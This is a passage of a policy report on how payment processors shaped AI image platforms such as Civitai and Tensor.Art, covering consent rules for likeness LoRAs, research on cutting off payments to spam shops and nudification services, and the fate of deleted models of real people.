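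A LoRA of a drawing style easily meets the rules on identity and consent because there is no depicted person to identify or ask for consent, which seems sensible. A generated picture of a lifelike adult is harder, since a reviewer may not know whether the person is real. iWantEmpire's *AI-Generated and Animated Content* shows how one adult platform handles this. A seller must submit a screenshot of the AI performer inside the software that created it, along with the software's terms of service. If the AI performer is modelled on a real person other than the account holder, the seller must also list that person in the content's paperwork. This gives the platform some evidence of where a face came from, though a screenshot doesn't prove that the face was made without photographs of a real person.

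Review before publication fits models worst. A moderator who has watched a video knows what viewers will see, but a model produces a new image each time, depending on the prompt and a random starting point. People can also combine LoRAs. A moderator might reasonably approve one LoRA that reproduces a woman's face and another that produces a sexual act, and a user could then load both. A hub with only 1,000 LoRAs has 499,500 possible pairs.

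Testing samples helps, but it can miss many failures. Suppose an inspector tries 100 prompts, chosen at random from those customers type, and passes the service if none produces a forbidden image. A service that fails on 3 percent of prompts would still pass about one time in twenty, since 0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.05. If it made a million images a month, 30,000 of them would be forbidden. Customers who want such images will also keep rewording their prompts until one works, which a random sample doesn't imitate.

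A base model is even harder to review because it can generate images of almost anything and may already have learned the faces of many famous people. Nobody can list everyone it might depict, so nobody can collect signed consent from all of them.

### One LoRA from upload to appeal

Suppose a hobbyist trains a LoRA on thirty publicity photographs of a television actress and uploads it to a model-sharing site under her name. The site sells image generation and allows explicit images, so its acquirer has registered it as an adult merchant. The sample pictures show the actress in a winter coat.

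The hobbyist easily passes the uploader check by showing a passport and signing the agreement. The check may still deter people who would be ashamed to attach their names to such a file.

The hub then has to decide whether the LoRA depicts the actress. A cautious hub would say that it does, because its purpose is to reproduce her face and the samples show her, even though the LoRA itself contains only numbers. In that case, the hobbyist must have verified her identity and age and be able to supply documents. She is publicly known to be an adult, but the hobbyist has no documents from her.

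The hobbyist does not have her consent either. Even a signed release from the original photo shoot would not be enough, because she would have agreed only to thirty particular photographs. The three forms of consent Mastercard requires cover appearing in content, its publication and its downloading. None of them clearly covers giving strangers a tool to make new pictures of her, some of them sexual. A hub that takes consent seriously would therefore have to refuse the file.

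If the hub treats the LoRA as a tool that depicts nobody, the upload goes to review. The moderator sees a well-known name and a picture of a woman in a coat, and finds nothing illegal. Her name is not a search term that suggests abuse, so the rule on search terms does not block the file either.

Three weeks later the actress discovers the LoRA and complains. The hub has seven business days to resolve the complaint, and must remove the file immediately if its review finds it illegal. Whether it is illegal may depend on the country and on what people have made with it. If she appeals, she has to show only that the file depicts her, and the hub must remove it unless it can establish her consent. By then other users have had three weeks to download it. The hub's monthly report to its acquirer will mention her complaint, and a temporary login would let Mastercard inspect the hub's paid pages,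 but neither would show what people are making with the file on their own computers.

The rules can therefore stop this LoRA if the hub asks for consent before publishing it. If the hub waits for the actress to appeal, it can stop little more than further downloads from its own site and use of the file on its own servers.

### Asking for consent to a named likeness

A hub could refuse any model of a named person unless the uploader proves that the person agreed. Payment companies have asked for something similar before. CCBill's *Merchant Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) allowed existing "celebrity sites" to continue if they followed a news or review format. Otherwise, the sites had to be able to produce a licence, consent from the rights holder, or a lawyer's written explanation of their right to use the material. Segpay also bars the unauthorised use of a celebrity's name, image or likeness.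 Civitai went further in May 2025 and banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

A consent rule would catch the actress's LoRA and many others like it, because people who share celebrity models usually want others to find them and so have a reason to use the real name. The rule would also let a performer license her own likeness, which a complete ban would not. It would take little work to apply, since the hub could hold back every upload with a person's name in its title until it received the consent paperwork.

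It would also stop some harmless files. Someone making a satirical film poster is unlikely to get a politician's signature. CCBill's third option, the lawyer's explanation, could allow such uses, but few hobbyists will hire a lawyer to share a free file.

The larger weakness is that uploaders choose the file names. If a file called "brunette, version 3" reproduces a famous actress, a moderator could recognise her from the samples, but the moderator has no way to know if it reproduces the uploader's former girlfriend. Face-recognition software would help only if the hub already had the former girlfriend's photograph, and few people would send one as a precaution to a site that hosts pornographic models. The rule would therefore protect celebrities much better than private individuals, who are also less likely to find the file and appeal.

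Some abuse doesn't require a likeness file. A user can give a general image-editing model one photograph of a classmate and ask it to remove her clothes. The hub that distributed the model never received her name or picture, so it had no opportunity to ask for her consent.

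## When has cutting off payments stopped an online trade?

A threat to end card payments influences a website's owner only if losing them would do real damage. The best evidence that it can do such damage comes from research on websites advertised by spam email. Around 2010, many of these websites sold medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. Computer scientists traced the banks that took the payments, then measured what happened when the owners of the copied brands complained.

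### The banks behind the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the point where the spam business would be easiest to interrupt. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and visited the sites behind almost all of them. Most of the shops belonged to affiliate programmes, in which a central company designs the shops, takes the payments and arranges delivery, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of each sale. One programme could run many shops under different names.

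A shop's pages do not show which bank is its acquirer, so the researchers made purchases to find out. They attempted 120 with prepaid Visa cards, using a new card each time, and the card issuer gave them the transaction records, which included a number identifying the acquirer. Of these attempts, 76 were authorized, and only 13 banks handled them. After weighting the shops by how much spam advertised them, the researchers estimated that three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods.

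Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian company, for example, had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised web addresses. But a spammer who lost an address could buy another for as little as a dollar, whereas a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange. The researchers found no middlemen, even among those who specialised in risky clients, who promised an account in under five days. For four months after the main study, the researchers kept placing orders. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks they used was new to the researchers, which suggests that few others wanted the business.

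A seller that loses its bank may also lose money it has already earned. Banks commonly hold back 10 percent of a high-risk merchant's sales for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. After six months, a bank could therefore be holding $600,000 from a shop with card sales of $1 million a month (0.10 × $1 million × 6), and the shop might forfeit all of it if the bank closed the account over a crime.

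### What happened when brand owners complained

The spam study showed where the trade looked fragile, but nobody had yet applied enough pressure there to test it. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, studied a real campaign in which brand owners bought counterfeits undercover and sent the evidence to the card networks, which passed the complaints to the acquirers. The researchers followed 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software, for over two years. They placed 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints.

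In all but a handful of cases, an account that drew a complaint disappeared from use within 30 days. The researchers then checked what happened the next time they ordered from the same programme. For comparison, they did the same with accounts that had fallen out of use without a known complaint:

| Result of the next order | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
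|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but these numbers are weaker evidence that complaints put anyone out of business. For medicines, the share of programmes that took no further order was slightly lower after a complaint, and the 38 percent for software represents only six accounts. Some sellers had learned to recognise the researchers, so a refused order did not always mean the seller had no bank.

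The sellers' own messages are stronger evidence. In late November 2011, the operators of the OEMPay programme told their spammers that its bank had stopped working and that they were closing while they looked for another. ("OEM" was the trade's name for counterfeit software.) One participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", and a week later news came that every such programme had closed. That was exaggerated, since at least two kept their banks by replacing the complaining company's products with other firms' software. Still, McCoy and colleagues describe the result as the "decimation" of card sales of counterfeit software.

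A Latvian bank used by several software sellers got into serious trouble that same month, in a banking crisis unrelated to spam. That must have added to the disruption, but the sellers had such difficulty finding a lasting replacement because of the complaints, not the crisis. The software manufacturer behind the campaign pursued every programme, and when one opened a new account, the manufacturer complained about that too. A bank that took on such a client could expect trouble within weeks. Complaints about medicines were patchier, and most of the medicine sellers, who were richer and more experienced, survived.

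### How the sellers adapted

Some medicine sellers tried to keep investigators out by phoning new customers or asking for identity documents. This lost them sales, because real customers disliked the checks. After one programme began to demand photo identification, a spammer complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were going through.

Others hid what they were selling by using the wrong merchant category code. In 2010 close to 90 percent of the medicine sales carried the correct code. After Visa tightened its rules in 2011, that share fell quickly, and in the last two months of the study about 70 percent of sales carried a wrong code. Sellers who used a wrong code risked losing the new account as soon as the bank noticed, and the bank no longer needed a brand owner's complaint to act.

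A few programmes gave up on cards and offered money transfers, cash on delivery, PayPal or Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues report that for the software sellers, "by all accounts this has not been successful". Customers had little reason to struggle with an unfamiliar payment method when another shop still took cards. More than 95 percent of revenue at one large online pharmacy had come through the card networks.

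Google (2015) later listed disrupting payments for illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software among its academic partners' successes. There is also some evidence from a trade that ships no goods. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, studied services that charge a fee to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Action against their payment accounts limited what the operators could do and made accepting payments riskier for them. AI image services are more like these services than like pharmacies, since they also sell computing work over the internet.

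### Nudification services charge for almost everything

The closest present-day case is the nudification service, a website or app that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, audited 20 such websites in July 2024. They had found 24 through campaign groups and online lists of "top" nudifying apps, but four had gone offline. They went through each site as a new visitor would and recorded its advertised features, prices and ways to pay. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photographs, so they did not test whether the tools worked.

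All 20 sites were businesses, and 19 explicitly specialised in undressing women. Eight gave visitors a free image, but blurred or watermarked it so that they would pay for a clean one. Excluding one site where a person did the editing for $20 an image, the cheapest paid plans charged an average of 31 cents an image, with prices ranging from 6 cents to $1.

Seventeen of the sites accepted cryptocurrency, and five accepted nothing else. Eight took PayPal and seven took credit cards. This is a big change from the spam shops, which could barely survive without cards. However, the audit counted payment options, not sales, and a site that takes both cards and cryptocurrency may earn most of its money from cards. Four sites gave customers a 10 to 20 percent discount for paying in cryptocurrency. The sites may have been passing on what they saved in fees, but the discount also suggests that many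 customers needed persuading to pay that way.

*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies online harms, covers 181 websites. A scan in March 2026 found references to the payment processors Square on 39 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. It also found Visa branding on 19 sites and Mastercard branding on 14. ISD did not check whether these sites could take the cards, and Visa's earlier search for child abuse sites had shown that a card logo is weak evidence that a site can.

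ISD also examined 28 of the busier sites by hand. It found "pay by card" options that ran through cryptocurrency companies, so the customer saw a familiar card form but the site received cryptocurrency. Some sites accepted credit that people buy inside another app. Both methods keep payment easy for the customer and make it harder for a bank to see what the money is for. They also make the nudification site depend on another company. A cryptocurrency company that takes cards needs its own acquirer, and a card network could threaten that relationship, though the company may have many lawful customers who would also be harmed.

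### Have the services survived?

AI nudifier sites have survived as a group, although some have shut down. In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a July 2025 investigation for the publication Indicator, Lakatos called the trade "remarkably resilient" after two years of lawsuits, new laws and action by technology platforms. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* tracked ten of the leading sites and found that they had more than 10 million visits in total in October 2025, up 4 percent in six months. Clothoff, one of the best known, had 1.98 million visits to its main address that month, more than double its monthly average for the first part of the year.

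ISD estimates a much larger audience of 40 million visitors a month across 181 sites. But it included face-swapping and general image-editing tools that people can use for the same purpose, so the difference between the two counts doesn't show that the trade quadrupled over the winter.

Income figures are poor. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) repeats Indicator's estimate of $36 million, which was made outside the companies and is not based on their accounts. In *Don't Look at This Photograph*, Graphika could not verify one service's claim that its referral scheme has earned its partners $2.6 million.

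Nobody appears to have published a nudification site's income before and after a payment processor dropped it, which would be the most useful measurement here. Steady traffic is weak evidence of steady income, because it includes visitors who found no convenient way to pay. Nor has anyone reported a campaign against these sites like the software manufacturer's, which targeted every seller and every replacement account. The sites' survival shows that scattered pressure has failed to end the trade, but it is much weaker evidence of what sustained pressure on payments would do.

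### When a cut-off is likely to work

Cutting off payments can stop a trade only if the sellers need the money. Spammers did, because everyone in the business worked for a share of the sales. Nudification services do too, because someone has to pay for the computers that produce each image. Eight of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues audited also paid partners to bring in customers. Where sites disclosed the rate, partners received 25 to 50 percent of the resulting revenue. If sales stop, the advertising soon stops, and eventually the service shuts down.

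A free LoRA has no such costs once its maker has trained it. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected posts over 41 days from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask strangers to make sexual images of someone. They counted 24,105 synthetic images and videos, made mostly with free models and shared add-on files. One person had produced 780 of them. They describe the community as non-commercial, although ISD saw a few 4chan users advertising for payment. Most of this production would therefore continue even if every card network refused to process payments for it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) likewise finds that much of the participation in making such images seems to need no financial reward.

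Some people do pay to have a file made. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a website where people hire freelancers, including offers to train a sexually explicit LoRA to order. A payment company can interrupt that sale, but once the buyer has the file, he can use it as often as he likes without paying again, whereas the customer of a nudification service has to keep buying credits.

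Customers must also be unwilling to follow the seller to a harder way of paying. The counterfeit software trade was an unusually good target because cryptocurrency was obscure in 2012. It is now a standard option on nudification sites. But Civitai's number of buyers fell after it lost card payments, and someone who wants to spend a few dollars on impulse may still give up when asked to open an account with a cryptocurrency exchange. The card forms that ISD found are a serious problem because they spare customers that step.

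The spam sellers could choose from only a few banks, so each account closure hurt their business. No one has published a similar count of the acquirers behind nudification services, and one can't be worked out from the logos on their pages. However, ISD found fewer businesses than websites. Among the 28 sites it examined closely, shared technical details suggested at least 12 groups of sites under common control. An investigator who identified one operator's accounts might therefore affect several sites at once, as happened with the spam programmes.

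Finally, someone has to keep making test purchases. The software manufacturer had money, a commercial reason to persist and an easy way to tell whether a sale was illegitimate, since it knew which sellers it had authorised. A woman whose classmate has made a fake nude from her photograph usually has none of these advantages, and may not know which service he used. Others could do the work for her. *How to Get Started* (2024), by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, explains how to find out which processor serves a website, and Bellingcat has used the approach on deepfake pornography. American state attorneys general have also written to payment companies about the problem. A tester could identify the acquirer by buying credits, without uploading anyone's picture.

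When a LoRA is free, the tester has nothing to buy. Buying image credits from the hub that hosts it would reveal only the hub's acquirer, not the people who had already downloaded the file.

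## What changed at Civitai when it lost card payments?

After Civitai's payment processor left in May 2025, people could still download LoRAs for free, but they could no longer pay by card to make images on the site. The company banned models of real people that same week. By September, the number of people buying its credit had fallen by more than half. Civitai then built a second site without sexual content to get card payments back. It kept most of the sexual content on the first site, although it said the processors had wanted all of it removed.

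### What Civitai sells

Customers use a credit called Buzz to pay for generating images and training LoRAs on Civitai's servers. A dollar buys about 1,000 Buzz. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's weekly change lists, includes an example of a job priced at 108 Buzz, or about 11 cents. Civitai also sells memberships that include a monthly supply of Buzz.

Civitai's *Blue Buzz Adjustments* describes two kinds of Buzz. People can buy yellow Buzz, give it as tips or use it to pay one another for custom work. Blue Buzz is free, and new users receive it when they join, while anyone can earn it by viewing advertisements. Users could originally spend both kinds on image generation and LoRA training, but they could not cash out blue Buzz or transfer it to others.

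The advertisements also bring in money, though probably not much. Civitai's *Path to Sustainability* explained that the company wanted income without putting more of the site behind a paywall. Its writer admitted to having used an ad blocker for over a decade and assumed that most readers used one too. When Pornhub's owner lost card payments, it could fall back on a large advertising business, which Civitai didn't have.

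Some of the revenue goes to the people who make the models. Each month Civitai sets aside part of the previous month's revenue and divides it among members in proportion to the yellow Buzz that each has "banked". If that pool halves, a creator with the same share of the banked Buzz earns half as much, even if just as many people use her models. A payment cut-off can therefore reduce what creators earn from making free files.

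Civitai has changed processors more than once. Stripe was still handling its payments in January 2024. That August, the company moved to Paddle, a merchant of record, and began sending customers to a separate address, civitai.green, to pay (Civitai, *Paddle*, 2024). Civitai has never named the processor that left in May 2025. It may have been Paddle, but the earlier contract doesn't prove it. Civitai also hasn't blamed the loss on a decision by Visa or Mastercard.

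### The ultimatum and the April bans

In October 2025 Civitai (2025) wrote that payment processors had told it in January to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. It stressed that the processors had not asked for better moderation or for less of the material. The processors have not given their side publicly, so Civitai is the only source for this account.

Civitai made its first big concession in April, but it fell well short of that demand. The company banned content showing incest, self-harm or fetishes involving "bodily excretions", according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also banned pictures of guns pointed at people and of "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. Models and images of real people could stay, but their makers could no longer earn money from them and they would be harder for other users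 to find.

Civitai could apply the new rules to images quickly. At the start of 2025 it was screening prompts with text patterns that covered 18,000 concepts and permutations, and each new rule needed engineering work. In March it began using software that compares generated images with a written policy. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) reports that adding the categories processors wanted took hours, and would have taken weeks with the old system. The new software checks images but not model files.

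404 Media described Civitai's changes as a failed attempt to satisfy its existing payment provider, but Civitai told users in May that it had needed them just to open discussions with specialist processors that accept high-risk clients. Both could be true. But if the January demand really was to remove all sexual content, Civitai is unlikely to have expected a ban on a few fetishes to meet it, so it was probably trying mainly to satisfy the specialist processors.

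### Two announcements in one week

On 20 May, Civitai warned users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that its processor would stop service on Friday 23 May. It urged them to buy Buzz in bulk or switch to an annual membership before then. Monthly memberships would lapse at renewal. Civitai planned to accept cryptocurrency within days, direct transfers from American bank accounts a week later, and cards again "next month". The processor stopped service on 22 May, a day early and without warning.

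Justin Maier, Civitai's founder and chief executive, told LA Weekly that the provider did not want to support platforms that allow "AI-generated explicit content". He said Civitai would look for a high-risk processor "rather than remove that category". Civitai had money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and told users it had months of funds left, so it could afford to keep allowing the content for a while.

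Civitai said the processor's policy, "not anything users did", had forced the cut-off. That is hard to judge without hearing from the processor. Journalists had repeatedly shown that people used the site to make sexual images of real people without consent, and OctoML, a computing supplier, had already dropped Civitai in 2023, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. A processor worried about such images might well state a broader objection to explicit AI content.

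On the day the processor left, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) applies the ban to private individuals as well as celebrities, and to non-sexual images as well as sexual ones. It also covers fan art of a film character who looks like the actor, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. The company called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the removals that week.

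Civitai also cited the Take It Down Act, an American law against non-consensual intimate imagery that President Trump had signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act. But the payment talks explain the ban's breadth and speed much better. A law about intimate images cannot explain a ban that covered even an image of Indiana Jones in a hat, and neither law set a deadline that week. The laws may still have made the prospective payment partners more nervous.

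Civitai gave up models of real people in the hope of regaining card payments, which it had already lost. Pornhub's largest removal also came after the card networks had left, but the two companies gave up different things. According to Maier, the processor that left Civitai objected to explicit AI content in general, and Civitai kept most of that. It gave up likenesses because the next processors asked about them.

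Civitai let uploaders access their banned models for what it called a short period. Users had begun organising to save copies earlier in May, and many of the models later reappeared on another model-sharing site, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai said it was working with others on ways to verify consent, which might let it readmit some likeness models.

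### Tensor.Art follows

After the May ban, many creators moved their models to Tensor.Art, one of Civitai's closest competitors, which hosts models and sells image generation. A feature called Civitai Import made the move easy.

On 11 July, seven weeks after Civitai's ban, Tensor.Art announced that it would restrict sexual content and anything based on real celebrities, and switch off the import feature. Maiberg (2025), in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, reports that the changes were to take effect within 72 hours. Tensor.Art asked creators to declare which of their models were free of sexual content, so that it would not restrict harmless ones by accident.

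Tensor.Art blamed "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations and regulatory authorities", without naming them. It said that the controversy over real people on Civitai had spread to it through its import feature, so a hub that imports files banned from another hub may also run into payment problems. That would make it harder for banned files to move to other sites that need card payments, but not to free sites.

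Tensor.Art restricted sexual content as a whole, which Civitai had refused to do, and there is no report that Tensor.Art had lost card payments first. It called the restrictions temporary and spoke of restoring "currently hidden content", so it had apparently hidden at least some of the models rather than deleted them.

According to *Civitai vs Tensor.Art* (2026), a comparison on a software directory, Tensor.Art reportedly made its main site entirely safe for work in November 2025 and moved sexual content to a separate paid site called TensorHub. The same page wrongly states that Civitai offers no LoRA training, so its account of Tensor.Art needs better confirmation. If it is right, Tensor.Art made this split about five months before Civitai did.

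### How many people kept buying

Civitai reported that 29,500 people bought Buzz in April 2025, its last full month with card payments, and 13,800 in September, which is 53 percent fewer. Between those months, the company tried gift cards, cryptocurrency and ZKP2P, a service for buying cryptocurrency from other people through ordinary payment apps. Its October list of these efforts does not include the bank transfers it had planned in May, so they may have had little success.

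Civitai's revenue probably fell by less than the 53 percent drop in buyers, but the company has published no figure. The buyers who remained probably spent more than average, because someone who uses the site every day has more reason to learn how to pay in cryptocurrency than someone who wants a few pictures. If they had each spent 2.1 times the earlier average, sales would not have fallen (29.5 ÷ 13.8 ≈ 2.14).

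The September count may also miss loyal customers. Civitai sold annual memberships and large packs of Buzz in the last days before the cut-off, so anyone who stocked up in May might not have needed to buy more by September.

Other changes could have driven people away even if card payments had continued. The real-person ban and the April rules removed things that some customers wanted. At the end of July, Civitai also removed the core models of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, from its on-site generator because Stability AI had forbidden their use for sexually explicit content. Civitai announced the removal in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). All of this happened between April and September, so the two monthly totals can't be used to separate the causes.

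A little evidence suggests that use of the site fell less than buying did. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), an article posted on Civitai, finds that the number of published generations in the first four days of July was 12 percent below the average for the first four days of each month from March to June. This makes sense, because people could still generate with free Buzz. But four days is a short period, and one of them was an American public holiday. The average also includes two months in which the new rules already applied, which would make the fall look smaller.

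Even with these doubts, the loss of cards very likely explains a large part of the 53 percent. Some of the ordinary shoppers whom Berg and colleagues studied left when they lost a preferred way of paying, and Civitai's customers had to use gift cards or cryptocurrency instead. Customers who paid with cryptocurrency could also lose money, because they could not recover a deposit below the minimum, which the deposit page sometimes failed to show until Civitai fixed it in September 2026.

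After Civitai lost card payments, 13,800 people still paid. The counterfeit software sellers had almost no success without cards, but their customers could go to a shop that still accepted cards. Civitai customers who wanted sexual images had fewer alternatives by mid-July 2025, because Tensor.Art had restricted them too. Civitai described those months as "survival mode" and stayed in business.

### Cards return, for half of the service

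In August 2025 the company opened Civitai Green, a view of the site that filtered out sexual content. On 13 October it turned Green into a separate service with its own credit, its own payments to creators, and card payments through Stripe. The original site, civitai.com, kept its sexual content and still did not accept cards.

Moving sexual content to a separate site seems to have mattered more than the quality of moderation in Civitai's agreement with Stripe. Civitai credited its moderation, because partners could see how closely it controlled what appeared on the site, and this probably helped. But the same company ran both sites with much the same moderation, and only the one without sexual content could take card payments. Stripe also bans AI-generated sexual content.

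Civitai had also blamed its difficulties on the open sharing of models, which it said made even high-risk processors nervous. But Stripe accepted Green even though Civitai advertised it as having the "same models" as civitai.com. Banning models of real people had not brought card payments back to the adult site after almost five months. The ban may also have been a condition for Green, but Civitai hasn't said so.

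To keep card money away from sexual images, the company introduced a third colour of Buzz and limited what people could do with the free kind:

| Buzz in October 2025 | How people got it | Where it worked | Could it pay for sexual images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Free, through activity and rewards | Both sites | No longer |
| Green | Bought on Civitai Green, including by card | Civitai Green | No |
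| Yellow | Bought without cards, or received from other users | Civitai.com | Yes |

Civitai admitted that restricting blue Buzz, its free credit, hurt people who made sexual images without paying. It gave as reasons the processors' requirements and the fact that people had used free credit to test how far they could get past the safety systems. Although blue Buzz was free, it worked on both sites, and Stripe would have had reason to dislike any credit that customers could earn on the site it served and spend on pornography on the other.

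Memberships were less strictly separated between the two sites than credits were. A membership bought on either site gave access to the creator programme on both, and a customer with two memberships got the benefits of the higher one everywhere. Someone could buy a membership on Green through Stripe and take part in the creator programme on civitai.com. The rules controlled which credits could pay for a sexual image, but they did not keep the two businesses' money entirely apart.

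### From civitai.com to civitai.red

In the same October announcement, Civitai promised that civitai.com "remains our freedom-first platform, that hasn't changed and won't change". About six months later, civitai.com became the safe-for-work site, and the mature content moved to a new address, civitai.red. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* dates the split to April 2026 and attributes it largely to pressure from payment processors.

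The month and the payment terms come from sources outside Civitai. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a rival's marketing page, also gives April 2026 and says that civitai.red takes only cryptocurrency. Civitai's own change lists from August to November 2026 confirm that the two sites exist and have separate terms of service. They mention both a cryptocurrency deposit page and "card-paying members", but don't specify which site either belongs to. This is consistent with civitai.com taking cards and civitai.red taking cryptocurrency, but Sogni, as a competitor, has an interest in making civitai.red sound inconvenient.

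The colours of Buzz support the idea that civitai.com took over Green's role. Since October 2026, contest winners who claim their prize on civitai.com have received green Buzz, while those who claim it on civitai.red can choose green or yellow. The well-known address, where new visitors are most likely to arrive, now belongs to the site without sexual content, and people who want that content have to go to civitai.red.

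Civitai kept some of its 2025 rules even after losing the card payments they were meant to protect. In September 2026 it revised the terms of civitai.red and dropped its rule on sexual content involving a mind-altered state, though it still prohibited drugs in such content and anything non-consensual. It kept the ban on incest and clarified that the ban covers "humanoid" characters as well as human ones. If civitai.red really has no card payments, fear of losing them cannot explain these remaining bans. Civitai may still hope to find a processor, may have other suppliers to satisfy, or may now simply prefer the rules.

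### Did the rules reach the model files?

Payment companies object to sexual content, so Civitai had to decide whether a LoRA that can produce sexual pictures was itself sexual content. Civitai has answered differently for different kinds of rules.

In October 2025, Civitai stopped letting people spend blue Buzz, its free credit, on sexual images, but still let them spend it on training LoRAs. It said that training "is still considered SFW [safe for work] infrastructure work" and that users could keep "making the tools" with blue Buzz, "just not certain types of images".

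That month, someone with only blue Buzz could no longer use Civitai to generate explicit pictures of an invented character. But he could spend the same Buzz to train a LoRA of the character on Civitai's servers, download the file and generate as many pictures as he liked at home. The rule stopped Civitai from supplying the images, but users could still make them cheaply if they had a suitable computer. Many people don't have one, so the restriction did affect some users.

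By October 2026 Civitai had tied its charges for training a LoRA more closely to the pictures used. Its training tool now rates the pictures a user supplies, and warns users without a membership that they must pay in yellow Buzz if any are mature. The rule still concerns only which credit pays for the training, and a user who pays in yellow Buzz gets the same file as before.

Since 6 November 2026, the owner of a model can give it one title, description and cover picture on civitai.com and another set on civitai.red. Software checks the civitai.com set for mature content, but "it stays one model", with the same downloads, reviews and files on both sites.

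An artist might offer a LoRA that improves the drawing of bodies. Its cover could be a nude on civitai.red and a dancer in costume, under a plainer title, on civitai.com. Visitors would download the same model weights from either site. Civitai.com also blocks mature images in its own generator, so a visitor could not make the nude there but could make it at home with the downloaded LoRA.

For sexual content, the payment rules mainly governed what Civitai displayed and what its own computers would generate, not the model weights. There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. Many general base models can produce nudity on request, so banning every file with that ability could strip the safe-for-work site of ordinary tools. That argument doesn't cover a LoRA made specifically for a sexual act, because its purpose is clear even if its cover picture is modest.

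The line may become harder to defend as Civitai sells more than image generation. By September 2026 some creators were charging Buzz for downloads. Badges on paid models show which colours of Buzz the seller accepts, normally including the colour of the site the customer is using. In November the company also opened a service for hiring creators to make a custom LoRA, and it holds the customer's Buzz until they accept the work. A customer who buys a file on civitai.com with Buzz bought by card has used the card to buy the weights themselves, which gives a processor a much better reason to ask what the file can do.

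Civitai treated models of real people differently. It removed them from the site, including those whose sample pictures were entirely innocent, rather than relying on a more modest cover or a different colour of Buzz. The payment companies' demands therefore led to the removal of the weights themselves, but only the copies that Civitai held.

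## What happened to the model files that were removed?

Many of the model files that Civitai deleted in 2025 are still in circulation. Volunteers copied thousands of them to other sites, and people who had already downloaded a file could keep it. But Civitai's ban closed the main public source of AI models of real people, and some files became hard to find. Nobody appears to have checked a complete list of the deleted files against what is still available, so the number that survived is unknown.

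### What people had downloaded before the ban

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the models of real people on Civitai shortly before the site banned them. They used the site's public data feed to find every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They relied on the tag because an initial check showed that almost all models with it reproduced a real person. They found 34,439 models, which people had downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five of the models were LoRAs.

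Uploaders also used the tag for people far less famous than film stars. More than 1,000 of the models had an Instagram tag as well, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. It is harder to tell from the tags how people used the files. Uploaders tagged 4,998 of them "sexy" but only 46 "nsfw". Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid the "nsfw" tag.

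In a separate part of the study, the researchers hand-labelled 15,349 reasonably popular models whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux. About 2,080 of these were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96 percent of those people were women. Nearly 1,900 of these models were on Civitai and about 200 were on Hugging Face, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because the researchers set a different minimum download count for each site.

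Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, used a different label, Civitai's own "person of interest" flag. In January 2025 the flag applied to 33,804 add-on files, about 15 percent of all those on the site. An uploader's tag and the site's flag can cover different files, so adding or subtracting the two totals would be meaningless.

Most uploaders probably weren't motivated by money. All the celebrity models together had received about 1.5 million Buzz in tips, or roughly $1,500. Civitai offered other ways to earn, including "bounties", which are public requests with a reward attached. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 that asked for a real person's likeness, a small number compared with tens of thousands of free models.

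A determined user can also replace a deleted file. Hawkins and colleagues cite tutorials for training a LoRA of someone in about 15 minutes with as few as 20 photographs and a powerful home graphics card. Half of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded celebrity models had shared only one, while a single account had shared 975. If prolific makers like that one stopped, noticeably fewer new models would appear, but their old files would still work.

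### The re-uploads to Hugging Face

Many of the likeness models that Civitai's users saved ended up on Hugging Face. 404 Media reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of them. The reporter worked from a list of deleted models that Wagner and Cetinic had supplied. Their data showed that Civitai had removed at least 50,000 models of real people.

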